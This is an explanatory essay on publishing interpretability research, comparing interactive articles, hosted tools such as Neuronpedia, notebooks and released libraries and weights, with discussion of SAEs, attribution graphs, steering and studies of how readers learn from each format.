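# Executable notebooks, open libraries and released weights as an alternative to interactive interpretability articles

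## Interactive articles, notebooks and released weights: what each one is

Interpretability is the part of AI research that studies what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks inside the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), requires mechanistic work to examine the model's internals as well as its inputs and outputs, and to support causal claims by changing those internals and observing the result.

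Researchers publish interpretability findings in several forms. An interactive article is a web article whose figures respond to the reader within choices the authors fixed in advance. Conlen's *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles* describes the medium as narrative text combined with interactive graphics and computational simulations. A notebook is a document that mixes text, runnable code and the code's saved output. Jupyter is the common format, and Google's Colab service, which has a free tier, runs notebooks in a browser on a remote machine. Researchers may also publish a software library or released weights, which are trained parameters that anyone can download. A hosted tool is a website that runs an interpretability analysis on the reader's own input without requiring any code.

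### What a finding consists of

To produce an interpretability finding, researchers record numbers that a model computes while processing some inputs, analyse those numbers, and interpret the result. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, for example, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic, the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continued with "Austin". It might have first identified the state as Texas, or it might have memorised the answer. The researchers found internal components associated with Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin, and concluded that the model does identify Texas as an intermediate step, alongside a shortcut. When they suppressed the Texas components and switched on the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

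Researchers call the recorded numbers activations. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes an activation as the amount a neuron fires. A neuron is one of the network's small computing units. Researchers also use the word for a whole vector, or ordered list, of these numbers.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, which works on each position separately. Neither module overwrites what came before. Both read from a running vector at each token position, the residual stream, and add their output to it. If $h_0$ is the vector a token starts with, then after layer $\ell$ the stream holds, leaving out some rescaling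 steps,

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{attention output}_k + \text{MLP output}_k\right).$$

Barez and colleagues consider transformers well suited to this kind of analysis, largely because each module's contribution is a separate term in a sum.

A programmer can read or change an activation by attaching a hook, a function that runs at a chosen point in the model. Changing an activation during a run to see how the output changes is called an intervention. As Nanda describes it in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, the programmer runs the network until it has computed the activation, edits or replaces the value, and then resumes the run. The swap of Texas for California was an intervention, and it ruled out the possibility that the Texas components were a by-product that played no part in the answer.

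Working out what an activation means is harder than reading it, partly because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues found neurons in an image-recognition network that responded to mixtures such as cats and cars. One common remedy is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned list. Each entry is called a feature and is a direction in activation space that often matches a recognisable concept. Some researchers use "feature" more loosely. Nanda uses it for a property of the input, such as "this text is Python code", and Lindsey and colleagues admit that their own notion remains fuzzy.

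A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it reconstructs an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing its own input (*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2026). It can therefore replace part of the model's computation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built a version whose features can write to every later layer, and used it to replace all the MLPs in a small 18-layer model. The resulting model chose the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of test prompts.

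The same researchers use such a substitute, corrected for its errors on a given prompt, to draw an attribution graph, which is a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output on that prompt. The weight of an arrow is the activation of the feature it leaves, multiplied by the strength of the connection to the feature it enters. Even after the researchers discard the unimportant parts, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Because the graph describes the substitute, the researchers use it to form hypotheses about the real model, which they then test by intervention. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

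### Five ways to publish one finding

Suppose a team trains an SAE on a small language model and reports that one feature responds to legal text. The team could publish this claim in any of five formats, which the table orders by how much the reader can change.

| Format | What the reader can change | What the reader can ask about the legal-text feature |
|---|---|---|
| Static figure | Nothing | Do the examples the authors chose look legal? |
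| Interactive figure | The view | What do the other examples look like, including the weak ones? |
| Hosted tool | The input text, often the feature's strength | Does the feature activate on a new sentence? |
| Notebook | Any step of the analysis | Does the result hold under a different method or dataset? |
| Library with released weights | The whole experiment, including the model | Does another model have a similar feature? |

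A static figure might show ten passages from court judgments, with the words that activated a feature shaded. The reader can decide whether "legal text" is a fair label for those ten. They are probably the passages with the highest activations, though, and the feature may behave differently on the thousands of passages where it activates weakly.

An interactive figure shows some of that range. The reader can scroll down the ranking and perhaps find insurance policies, then terms of service, then parish council minutes. In Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues' article, hovering over a detector shows a heatmap of where in the image it fired, and clicking on it leads to the earlier detectors that contributed most to it. Google's PAIR research group published a map of 16,384 SAE features that readers can hover over and search. In both cases, the authors chose the available views in advance. A reader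 who suspects that the legal-text feature actually tracks formal phrasing can look for a telling example among those provided, but cannot enter a new one.

A hosted tool lets the reader test a feature's label on new text. For example, they can type "The tenant shall vacate the premises forthwith", then "The tenant has to move out now", which means the same in plainer words. If only the first activates the feature, a label that describes just the shared meaning needs work. Neuronpedia is the main site of this kind. The post that introduced it, *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research*, argues for live testing because the examples that activate a feature most strongly can be misleading. It demonstrates this with a feature that seemed to concern Star Wars, tested on a new sentence about Obi-Wan and Palpatine. Neuronpedia also offers steering, a simple intervention in which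 the user adjusts a feature and watches the model's output change. Users are limited to the analyses the site provides and the models and features it hosts.

A notebook removes the first of those limits. According to *Useful starting code for interpretability*, a list of notebooks for beginners, a reader can copy one in a click or two, typically run it unmodified, and then adjust it. For the legal-text feature, the reader could feed in five thousand contracts and five thousand novels and count how often the feature activates in each set. They could also test whether the feature identifies contracts better than a search for the word "hereby", a comparison the authors may not have considered or wanted to publish.

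The distinction between a notebook and a library is less sharp, since most notebooks call a library. A notebook contains one worked analysis, while a library provides reusable parts for new ones. With released weights, the user does not have to train an SAE. An SAE learns its list of features from one model's activations, so the legal-text feature cannot simply be moved to another model. The reader needs an SAE trained on the second model and must then search its list for a counterpart. Released sets of SAEs make this feasible for some models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* mentions separate sets for GPT-2, Gemma and Llama, three families of language models whose weights are public.

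Readers get less guidance from the author as they get more control. *CSE512 Narrative*, a set of University of Washington course slides on data journalism, describes this trade-off as a range from author-driven work, with strong ordering and heavy messaging, to reader-driven work, with weak ordering and free interactivity. A newcomer who opens a library isn't told which of its thousands of features deserve attention.

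Authors have rarely had to choose just one format. The journal Distill operated from 2016 to 2021. When it published *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* in March 2018, the team also released a visualisation library called Lucid and a set of Colab notebooks. In a blog post of the same name, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) promised that readers could use these to reproduce the article's visualisations at the click of a button. In July 2021 the journal's volunteer editors announced a hiatus, as they were short of energy and no longer convinced that a journal was the right vehicle. That December Anthropic's interpretability researchers began publishing interactive articles on their own site, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, and gave Distill's hiatus as the reason. The site was still active in June 2026, when it carried Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026). Both articles on attribution graphs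 appeared there in March 2025, and in May Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) added a library, a demonstration notebook and a Neuronpedia interface for the same method.

### Understanding, checking and building

A reader may want to understand a release's claim, check it, build on it, or do all three. A format that works well for one of these purposes can be useless for another.

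To understand a result, readers need a clear account of what the researchers claim and how the mechanism works, but they do not always need interaction. Lindsey and colleagues provide the interactive graph interface that their team uses, but warn that it is fairly complex and takes time to learn. So they also present every key result in a simplified diagram, and tell readers that they can follow the paper without using the interface.

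To check a paper's claim, a reader needs a test that the claim could fail. Browsing the paper's examples is a weak test because the authors chose them. Trying a new sentence is a better test, and intervening on the model is better still when the claim is about causes. Building on the paper means using its parts to study a different question, which requires code and weights that work outside it.

The circuit-tracing work shows that a detailed interactive article can be published without the model's weights. Anthropic does not release the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so readers of the March 2025 article could explore the graphs on the page in great detail, but nobody outside the company could compute a new one for that model. To help others replicate the method, Ameisen and colleagues shared guidance on building the transcoders, details of how they prune the graphs, and the code for the interface.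 The May release let outsiders generate graphs for supported open models, including the small Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, and change feature values to test what they found. This is very useful for building on the method and lets outsiders check it, but they still cannot check what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when the prompt mentions Dallas.

People often use "checking" to mean both re-running and replication. A re-run executes the original code on the original inputs. If someone re-runs the legal-text notebook and gets the same ten court judgments, they have learned that the code works and produces the published figure. The label could still be wrong, because those ten passages would fit "formal phrasing" equally well. A replication tests the claim with new code, another model or new data, so it can expose a mistake that the original code repeats every time.

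"Reproduce" can mean re-running code or replicating a finding. Barez and colleagues released notebooks that reproduce key findings from the methods they survey. A reader who executes one unchanged is re-running their code, even where the finding came from another group. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, is a replication in the stricter sense because Goodfire trained its own cross-layer transcoders. It trained them for GPT-2 Small, an old and openly available model, on 100 million tokens of public web text.

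A failed replication is harder to interpret than a failed re-run, where the likely cause is a changed software package, a missing file or a bug. Suppose someone trains a second SAE on the same model and finds no legal-text feature in it. The original claim may have been wrong. But Barez and colleagues list instability across seeds, the random starting points of training, among the known failure modes of SAEs, so the missing feature may be due more to the second SAE than to the model.

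## Deciding which readers the release is for

A team with a finding to release usually has several kinds of reader in mind, and no single format suits them all. Members of the public want to know roughly what the researchers found. Students want to understand the method well enough to use it. Policy readers, such as civil servants and legislative staff, need to know how far they can rely on a claim, and auditors may have to test it themselves. Specialists in other fields may know things the team does not. For example, a contract lawyer can probably judge better than a machine-learning researcher whether a feature responds to legal text. Other interpretability researchers mostly want parts they can reuse.

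The table gives rough estimates of what each format requires. A GPU, or graphics processor, is the kind of chip most people use to run neural networks.

| Format | Skill | Time to a first useful result | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive article | Reading, plus whatever machine learning the text assumes | Minutes | A browser, preferably not on a phone |
| Hosted tool | Choosing a good test input and interpreting the numbers that come back | Minutes, once the interface is familiar | A browser |
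| Notebook | Reading Python, and writing it for anything the author did not anticipate | About an hour | A browser and a borrowed GPU, if the model is small |
| Library with released weights | Programming and knowledge of the method | Days | A GPU with enough memory for the model and the weights |

A format that needs only a browser can still be too hard for a beginner. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) classes Anthropic's interactive articles with tools for expert analysis, because readers often need a deep background in machine learning to use them well. Neuronpedia's users also have to know what a feature is and why a high activation might mislead them. Someone who has a coding agent run a notebook no longer needs to program, but still needs to know which result would count against the claim.

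Policy readers and auditors need different things. A legislative adviser is unlikely to spend an afternoon in a notebook, and would get more from a plain statement of the claim, the model it covers and the tests it failed, with the name of someone independent who has checked it. An auditor does that checking and needs the code and weights. If a team can only serve one, it should probably serve the auditor, since the adviser can read the auditor's report. This is a judgement based on the two jobs, as none of the studies below set out to recruit either group.

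### How people behave on interactive articles

Conlen collected unusually detailed logs of how people read three interactive articles, on musical rhythm, guitar tuning and dimensionality reduction. Interpretability researchers also use dimensionality reduction, a family of methods for drawing complicated data on a flat chart. Software in each page recorded how far readers scrolled, how long they stayed and every change they made to a control. Most readers seem to have arrived from Twitter, Hacker News, Reddit and similar sites, so they were reading by choice and didn't expect a test. Except for the session counts, the figures in the table cover only readers on desktop or laptop computers.

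| | Rhythm | Dimensionality reduction | Guitar tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions on all devices | 10,000 | 7,055 | 55,193 |
| Median time on the page | 86 seconds | 116 seconds | 78 seconds |
| Readers who reached the end | 73% | 76% | 45% |
| Use of a main interactive part | 85% played the rhythms | About 45% used the buttons for comparing algorithms | 23% tuned all six strings |
| Use of a more demanding part | Not comparable | About 15% used a button and then explored the resulting chart | 2% adjusted the detailed sound controls |

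The share of readers who "interacted" depends heavily on what counts as interaction. In the rhythm article, a reader could start the audio by moving the cursor over a graphic, which is easy to do by accident. In the dimensionality reduction article, readers were supposed to move a slider that changed how a chart arranged a set of artworks, then look at what had happened to the artworks. The median reader never touched the slider. Only about 5% went back and forth between moving it and inspecting artworks, and Conlen concluded that this part of the article had not worked as intended.

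Most interpretability figures are more like that slider than a guitar. Readers learn from them by making comparisons, such as between a feature's strongest examples and its weak ones. This takes patience, and few visitors who stay for under two minutes will manage it. Phone users stayed for even less time, with medians between 20 and 41 seconds, although some of the interactive parts did not work on their screens.

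Readers used the graphics that were central to the story, such as the guitar, but often missed material that appeared only after a click. Of the desktop readers who reached the end of the dimensionality reduction article, 41% never opened the descriptions of the other algorithms, which they would have needed to use the methods properly. Conlen advises writing the article so that it makes sense to readers who don't interact with it.

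Newsrooms reached similar conclusions. The Mario Blog quotes Archie Tse, then deputy graphics editor of the New York Times, explaining why the paper was making fewer interactives: "Readers just want to scroll." Gregor Aisch measured how many readers clicked a prominent button in a couple of graphics from 2015 and found that 85% did not, though they may well have read the graphic. As the figure passed from a conference talk to another talk, a blog post and a business magazine, it turned into the more famous claim that 85% of the paper's online readers ignore interactive graphics. Aisch corrected that claim in *In Defense of Interactive Graphics* (2017).

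Aisch also gives a good reason to build for the minority who do click. One Times graphic summarised election results in 20 European countries, and readers could hover over the bars to see party names and vote shares. Keen readers from many of those countries checked the numbers and found so many errors that the graphic needed what Aisch calls a sad record number of corrections. Aisch thinks nobody would have spotted any of them without the hover text. If an interpretability article lets readers see all of a feature's examples, a handful may check its label against them. A low click rate therefore matters much less to a team that wants its mistakes found than to one that wants most readers to understand something.

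### Whether interaction helps people learn

You can't tell from logs whether readers learned anything. The usual starting point for that question is a 2020 review in Distill by Fred Hohman, Conlen and colleagues, reprinted in Conlen's dissertation. The review connects some sixty interactive articles to research in education, journalism and visualisation. Part of its argument is that attractive material improves readers' attitudes, that readers with better attitudes spend longer on the material, and that time spent predicts learning. Any of these steps could fail, and the median times above suggest that the second is often weak.

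The review has stronger evidence for some specific techniques. Asking readers to predict a trend before they see the data improves their recall, and so does quizzing them, especially if they are then given the right answer. Breaking an explanation into short pieces that readers can pause also helps. The evidence on animation is mixed, and researchers still dispute whether it generally beats a well-designed static graphic. In one experiment, readers preferred scrolling or stepping through a story to reading a conventional static article, but engagement did not differ between scrolling and stepping. In an interview with Storybench, Hohman summed up the benefit as a "moderate boost in information retention".

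Most of the well-supported techniques don't require an expensive custom graphic. An author can ask "What do you expect this feature to do on a tax form?" above a notebook cell and answer it below the cell, as easily as in an interactive article.

The most relevant trial tested *Transformer Explainer*, a website that runs GPT-2 in the reader's browser. Readers can type text and watch it pass through the model, open individual steps to see the arithmetic, and change settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of the next token is. Cho and colleagues built the tool and ran the trial. They recruited people online who wanted to learn how text-generating AI works but knew little about it, and randomly assigned them to the tool, a well-known illustrated blog post, or videos by the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. The researchers trimmed the material so that all three covered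 the same ideas. Participants studied for up to 45 minutes, then took a seven-question multiple-choice quiz without notes.

People who used the tool answered 73.3% of the questions correctly on average, significantly more than the blog group or the video group (p = 0.021 for both, on one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the direction the researchers expected). The tool's clearest advantage over the blog was on questions about how the model turns its final calculations into a choice of word, which is the part of the process that readers could adjust themselves.

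The result is encouraging but has some weaknesses. The final sample had 90 people, about 30 per group, after the researchers excluded another 38 for failing simple questions about the material, rushing the quiz or barely using what they were given. Those questions differed between the groups, so the exclusions may have removed different sorts of people from each. Two of the three instructors who chose the learning objectives and helped review the quiz also co-wrote the paper. The participants were paid and took the quiz straight after studying, whereas the median visitor to Conlen's articles left within two minutes.

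Asking readers how much they have learned can be misleading. The video group rated their own understanding about as highly as the tool's users did, but their quiz scores were as low as the blog group's. Cho and colleagues suggest that a smooth narrative can create an illusion of understanding. This weakens studies that rely on ratings. In *Diffusion Explainer* (2023), for example, participants rated an interactive tool for learning about image generators 4.18 on average for explaining how prompts guide the image, against 3.55 for a blog post. Participants evidently preferred the tool, but the ratings don't establish whether they understood more.

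An earlier version of *Transformer Explainer* also showed that interaction needs guidance. In a preliminary study with 145 people, 74% preferred the tool to a blog post, but some found it hard to get started, and the ratings for ease of use and understanding left room for improvement. The team then added a card with step-by-step instructions on what to click and what to notice. The quiz trial tested this guided version, so it supports combining explanation, animation and live experiment, but provides little evidence of how newcomers would do with the live model alone.

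Speed may be part of what makes interaction useful. *Explorable Proofs* (2026) describes an interface that lets people step through a mathematical proof with worked examples. Participants who used it answered questions about the proofs more correctly and in more detail than those who used a chatbot baseline. They called up 10.8 examples on average, while people using the baseline submitted 2.8 queries. The researchers think the ease of switching between examples mattered, although they also mention novelty and the shorter text as possible factors. If they are right about switching, a notebook that takes two minutes to process each new sentence will discourage the experimentation that makes it worth running.

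### Showing activations to people who will never run code

*Transformer Explainer* teaches how a transformer works in general. A group at the MIT Media Lab has twice tried using interpretability to show ordinary users what is happening inside the particular chatbot they are talking to.

In the first experiment in *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), 80 people in the United States each designed a chatbot for emotional support by writing its system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation begins. The researchers measured how strongly each prompt activated traits such as empathy, honesty and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter or agree). They represented each trait as a direction in the activations of the model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. To find that direction, they had the model answer the same questions under opposite instructions, such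 as to be compassionate or to be detached, and subtracted the average activations of one set of answers from those of the other. A prompt's score was how far its activations pointed in that direction. The researchers showed 42 participants the scores as wedges of different lengths in a circular chart, and the others chatted without the chart.

Before seeing any scores, participants predicted how strongly their prompt would produce each trait. Their average predictions differed significantly from the scores for 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic. However, their predictions correlated with the scores on all 15 traits, so they had a reasonable idea of which prompts would produce more empathy and were mostly wrong about the level. To compare levels, Karny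 and colleagues had to convert the participants' answers to the scale of the scores, and they acknowledge that this may have made the predictions look more extreme than they were.

The chart did not change what people did. Those who saw it wrote 1.64 different prompts on average, against 1.58 in the other group, and both groups ended up with similar chatbots. Those who saw the chart were no more confident about predicting unintended behaviour, but they rated it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness, and most wanted to use it again.

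The group with the chart also trusted their chatbot more afterwards, with an average of 5.60 out of 7 against 5.13 (p = 0.042). This is the main benefit the paper claims, but the evidence for it is weak. That group was already slightly, though not significantly, more trusting at the start, and the change in trust over the session did not differ between the groups. Even if the effect is real, more trust is not obviously an improvement. A useful display should have lowered the trust of one participant, who reported asking for honesty, seeing on the chart that the chatbot was not prioritising it, and then receiving false information.

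The second experiment was larger and tested something closer to understanding. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) recruited 246 people and used a bigger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with only six traits. All participants first had a ten-minute conversation without a display. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a second conversation with no display, a static chart computed from the system prompt, or a chart that updated after every message. The updating chart also plotted each trait's history and highlighted the largest change at each turn.

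The score for a trait was

$$s = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2},$$

where $v$ is the trait's direction and $a$ is the model's activation at the last token of the user's message, just before the reply begins. The researchers rescaled these scores so that they were comparable across traits. After the conversation, participants rated the chatbot on each trait, and the researchers calculated each person's error:

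$$\text{error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{6}\sum_{t=1}^{6}\left(\text{rating}_t - \text{score}_t\right)^2}.$$

For the main comparison, $\text{score}_t$ was the trait's average over the whole conversation. People with either display had errors 0.36 standard deviations smaller than people with none, a modest effect. Errors were also 0.32 standard deviations smaller with the updating chart than with the static one (p = 0.037), but this difference did not appear when the researchers compared the ratings with the scores at the start or the end of the conversation. The displays helped most when the chatbot had a role-playing persona, which users found harder to judge.

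Karny and colleagues call this better calibration, but they measured it against the average of the scores that the updating chart had itself shown participants turn by turn. The researchers reply that participants couldn't just read off the answer, since they had to combine many readings into one judgement. That is true, but someone who remembered roughly where the wedges had been would do well without having learned anything about how the chatbot behaved.

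In one of the paper's cases, a participant asked the role-playing chatbot for advice about making friends, largely disregarded the updating chart, and gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy. The replies read as supportive, but the empathy score was negative at every turn, so the participant had one of the larger errors in the group. The activations may have reflected a coldness that wasn't apparent in the text, or the score may have been wrong about this conversation, in which case the participant was right to ignore it. The researchers had validated the scores by checking that they rose and fell with the level of each trait specified in a system prompt. This is good evidence that the scores track instructions, but it doesn't settle what to conclude when a score and a kind-sounding reply disagree.

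The two experiments also had different results for trust. In the second, trust and confidence in predicting the chatbot rose only among people without the display. The researchers think the display tempered overconfidence, which would be a better outcome than the extra trust in the first study. The designs differ in too many ways to say which result is more typical.

A team that wants to reach people who will never run code can expect them to use a display of a model's internals happily, and they may adopt its numbers as their own. One participant with the static chart used it to guide their ratings and concluded that the chatbot had matched its prompt very well. They rated it mildly sycophantic, although its scores had pointed towards honesty on most turns. Users like this cannot tell whether a chart is out of date, or whether a trait direction measures something other than its label. In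 the first study, the intended level of hallucination (making things up) explained only 34% of the variation in its score, against 73% to 90% for the best five traits, but its wedge on a chart would look as trustworthy as the others.

Someone else therefore has to test the display on these users' behalf, and that person will need the code. A team that releases only the interface asks the readers least able to check it to trust it.

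### Who runs notebooks

There is much less evidence about notebook readers. None of the trials above gave participants a notebook, so they cannot show whether running code teaches people more than exploring a figure does.

ARENA, a training programme for people who want to work on the engineering side of AI safety, publishes its curriculum online, including material on the interpretability of transformers. Participants learn largely through exercises in which they write missing pieces of code and run tests on them. The course is indirect evidence that notebooks can work for people who already program and have set aside weeks to learn, but an author can infer almost nothing from it about a journalist or civil servant who opens the same notebook for ten minutes.

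Released code also affects people who never see it. Karny and colleagues used TransformerLens, an open library for reading and changing a model's activations, to record activations from a model with public weights for their first experiment. Their participants saw only a coloured chart. Someone who releases a library should count the people who build interfaces with it as readers, and perhaps the users of those interfaces too.

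Usage counts mostly measure reach, so they are a poor substitute for the missing evidence. A library's download count includes automated systems that reinstall it each time they test other programs. It also rises when one person opens the same Colab notebook repeatedly, because Colab often provides a new machine on which the library has to be installed again. A count of people who copied a notebook would not distinguish those who ran every cell from those who only saved it for later.

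Page statistics have similar problems. In the logs of the rhythm article, the median desktop visit lasted 86 seconds, but the mean was 3,224 seconds, or nearly an hour. Some readers probably left the page open while they did other things, so an author who saw only the mean might overestimate how long people spent reading. *Transformer Explainer* had attracted over 490,000 users by 2026, but most of what is known about learning from it comes from the 30 or so people who used it and then took the quiz.

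An author would learn more from a small test with the intended readers. If the aim is understanding, the author can show a few readers a new sentence and ask them to predict whether the feature will activate. If the aim is checking, the author can put a deliberate mistake in a draft and see whether anyone finds it. For a library, the most informative test is probably to ask someone outside the team to use it to answer a question that the documentation doesn't cover. Five people are too few for a publishable result, but enough to reveal major problems, such as a main figure that none of them understands.

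### Tools for research and tools for explanation

Andy Matuschak, who wrote the interactive textbook *Quantum Country* with Michael Nielsen, objects to building representations only for teaching. He thinks a representation built for research can also serve explanation, while one built only to explain is limited. If he is right, a release meant to equip researchers could also help teach newcomers.

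Interpretability provides some support for this. Anyone who learned to read attribution graphs in Anthropic's interface had learned a skill that researchers use, and could apply it to new prompts once the company released its tools. By contrast, someone who has mastered *Transformer Explainer* can type in any sentence but still cannot use it to find out whether the model has a feature for legal text.

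Research tools also get tested through use in a way that teaching tools may not. If a graph leaves out something important, researchers who rely on it have a good chance of discovering the omission. An author who builds a figure only to present a finding already knows what it should show, and may never notice that it would look just as convincing if the finding were false.

The objection is less persuasive for the general public. Even Anthropic's researchers supplemented their interface with simplified diagrams to explain their results. Cho and colleagues hid most of the model's detail until readers asked for it and added a guide, and their readers scored higher on a quiz than readers of a good blog post. These participants had no research question, so they would have gained little from a research tool.

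Matuschak's argument is strongest for students who intend to become researchers, and for researchers in other fields who have questions of their own. The lawyer who doubts the legal-text label needs a research tool that requires no programming, and a hosted tool comes closest to that. For these readers, a team can start from the tools it already uses and work on making them easier to learn. A team that also wants to reach the public should expect to make something separate, even if only a few static diagrams and a page of clear prose.

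## Building an interactive article or using a hosted tool

A polished interactive article takes a lot of work. When the volunteer editors of Distill explained in July 2021 why they were stopping, they said they had often spent 50 hours or more on a single early submission, redesigning diagrams, working on the prose and helping the authors decide how to present the science. They compared this to writing a short article of their own. They did it unpaid, alongside their regular jobs, and their hours came on top of the authors' own.

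After four years, Distill's editors concluded that the main obstacle to making interactive articles was the effort they took and the unusual combination of scientific and design skill they required. The journal's founders had thought researchers held back because institutions would not count interactive articles as real publications, and that a proper journal would solve the problem. The editors abandoned that view because open-minded institutions took good work seriously wherever it appeared, and conservative ones remained unconvinced.

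The editors also often saw a draft only after its foundations were set, when their advice came too late. Many authors hadn't realised how much work lay ahead. A team planning an interactive article should therefore bring in someone who can design figures while it is still deciding what the article will claim.

The 50 hours are the editors' own estimate, and they set themselves extremely high standards. Very little of the work they describe is programming, which matters more than the exact number of hours.

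Distill's editors recommended that future authors self-publish, and left the journal's page template free for anyone to use. David Ha and collaborators had already done this with an article on world models, which they hosted on GitHub. The template provides typography and layout, but authors still have to make every figure.

### Tools that make interactive articles cheaper to write

Conlen, who collected the reader logs on rhythm and guitar tuning, has also worked on several tools for authors, including Idyll. An author writes the text in Markdown, a plain-text formatting language, and adds components such as sliders and charts. Idyll turns this into a web page where moving a slider updates a chart. If the author wants a kind of chart that nobody has built yet, somebody has to program it.

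For *Fidyll*, a successor tool, Conlen and Heer (2022) first interviewed seven people who present data for a living, including journalists, machine-learning researchers and a map librarian. One had drawn the same analysis three times, in JavaScript for a web page, in Python for a notebook and as a static image for a report. Most wanted to publish in more formats but lacked the time or programming skill. A machine-learning researcher complained that arranging a graphic well is "work that is not even seen".

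Fidyll removes much of the repetition. It treats a graphic as a function of parameters, and an article as a sequence of steps, each with its own text and parameter values. The author can add controls that let readers try other values. In an article about the legal-text feature, the parameter might be how strongly the feature must activate before a passage appears. The first step would show court judgments, the second would lower the threshold until insurance policies appeared, and readers could then move the threshold themselves. Fidyll turns one source file into a scrolling article, a version with less motion, a PDF, a slideshow and a narrated video.

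Conlen and Heer wrote three articles this way and counted the lines of markup. The longest needed 320 lines besides its text, compared with 3,337 in the equivalent Idyll files for its static, slideshow and scrolling versions. Across the three articles, this approach reduced markup by 82% to 90% for all formats together, and by 33% to 82% for a single format. The counts leave out the code that draws the graphics, which the author has to supply in either case. Line counts are also only loosely related to hours of work, and Conlen and Heer had designed the tool.

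Fidyll can make a figure interactive even when a slow program draws it. It runs the program in advance for every setting a reader could choose, and stores the images. One of the articles, on climate policy, had 22 combinations, which took a 2018 laptop just under an hour. If a figure has $k$ controls and control $i$ has $n_i$ positions, the number of images is

$$N = n_1 \times n_2 \times \cdots \times n_k,$$

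so three sliders with twenty positions each already need 8,000. This approach can't work for text that readers type themselves. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which allows roughly $10^{47}$ different inputs of only ten tokens. A figure that accepts any sentence has to run the model, either in the reader's browser, as *Transformer Explainer* does with GPT-2, or on somebody's server.

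Academics also usually need a PDF to submit to conferences and journals. *Living Papers*, by Heer, Conlen and colleagues, describes a system that generates the PDF and an interactive web page from the same Markdown file. It looks up references from their identifiers, adds pop-up previews of them to the web page, and lets authors import figures from Observable, a JavaScript notebook service. To make the PDF, it opens the web page in an automated browser and takes pictures of the interactive parts.

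Those pictures may mean little on paper. Heer and colleagues give the example of an article built around a physics simulation, which can become illegible in print unless the author marks the simulation as web-only and chooses snapshots to replace it.

| Tool | What it automates | What the author still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Distill template | Typography and page layout | Write the text and make every figure |
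| Idyll | Connecting text, controls and graphics on a web page | Write the text and program any new kind of graphic |
| Fidyll | Layout in five formats, and images computed in advance | Write the text, supply the graphics, and choose the stops and controls |
| Living Papers | References, previews, and a web page and PDF from one file | Write the text, supply new graphics, and decide what print readers see |

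All of these tools save production work, but they don't provide the kind of advice that Distill's editors spent their evenings giving, such as that the legal-text article should show weak activations as well as strong ones.

### What a reader can do on Neuronpedia

With a hosted tool, the team doesn't have to build an interface. On Neuronpedia, a reader who wonders whether a model has a legal-text feature can search in two ways. They can type "legal text", and the site looks for features whose labels have a similar meaning. Or they can paste in a sentence from a tenancy agreement, and the site runs the model on it and lists the features that respond most. The second search works even if the feature's label is wrong.

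Each feature has its own page. The page shows the passages that activate the feature most, how often it activates, and which tokens it makes the model more or less likely to produce next. The page also has a box where the reader can try a new sentence.

If the feature responds to legal language, the reader may want to know whether it also affects what the model writes. In Neuronpedia's *Steering*, the user selects a model, adds a feature, sets its strength with a slider and sends a message. The ordinary model replies on the left of the screen and the steered model on the right. If the steered model's bedtime story is full of legal terms such as "hereinafter", the feature probably influences the output.

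The slider can mean different things depending on the method. If $a$ is the model's activation, $v$ the feature's direction and $s$ the strength, the default method replaces $a$ with

$$a' = a + s\,v.$$

An alternative splits $a$ into a part along $v$ and a part $a_\perp$ at right angles to it, and rescales only the first:

$$a' = a_\perp + s\,\frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,v.$$

With the second method, a strength of 1 changes nothing and a strength of 0 deletes everything along that direction, so it is better for testing whether the model needs the feature. Under the default method, a negative strength subtracts the same amount at every token, including those where the feature was not active, so it can push the model into a state it would never normally reach. A third method keeps the activation along $v$ within a set limit.

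Users can also generate attribution graphs through the interface that came with Anthropic's May 2025 release. Neuronpedia's creator, Johnny Lin, writes in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (2025) that the user types a prompt, clicks a button and gets a graph a few seconds later. Hovering over a point in the graph shows a description of the feature it represents, and users can group related features and save a simplified version. Users had generated almost 5,000 graphs by mid-June.

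Two months later the site added a way to test a graph. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) demonstrates it on the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When Lin suppressed the "capital" feature group, the model answered "Texas". When Lin suppressed the Texas group instead, it answered "Albany", the capital of New York. Adding a California feature produced "Sacramento", as it had in Anthropic's experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

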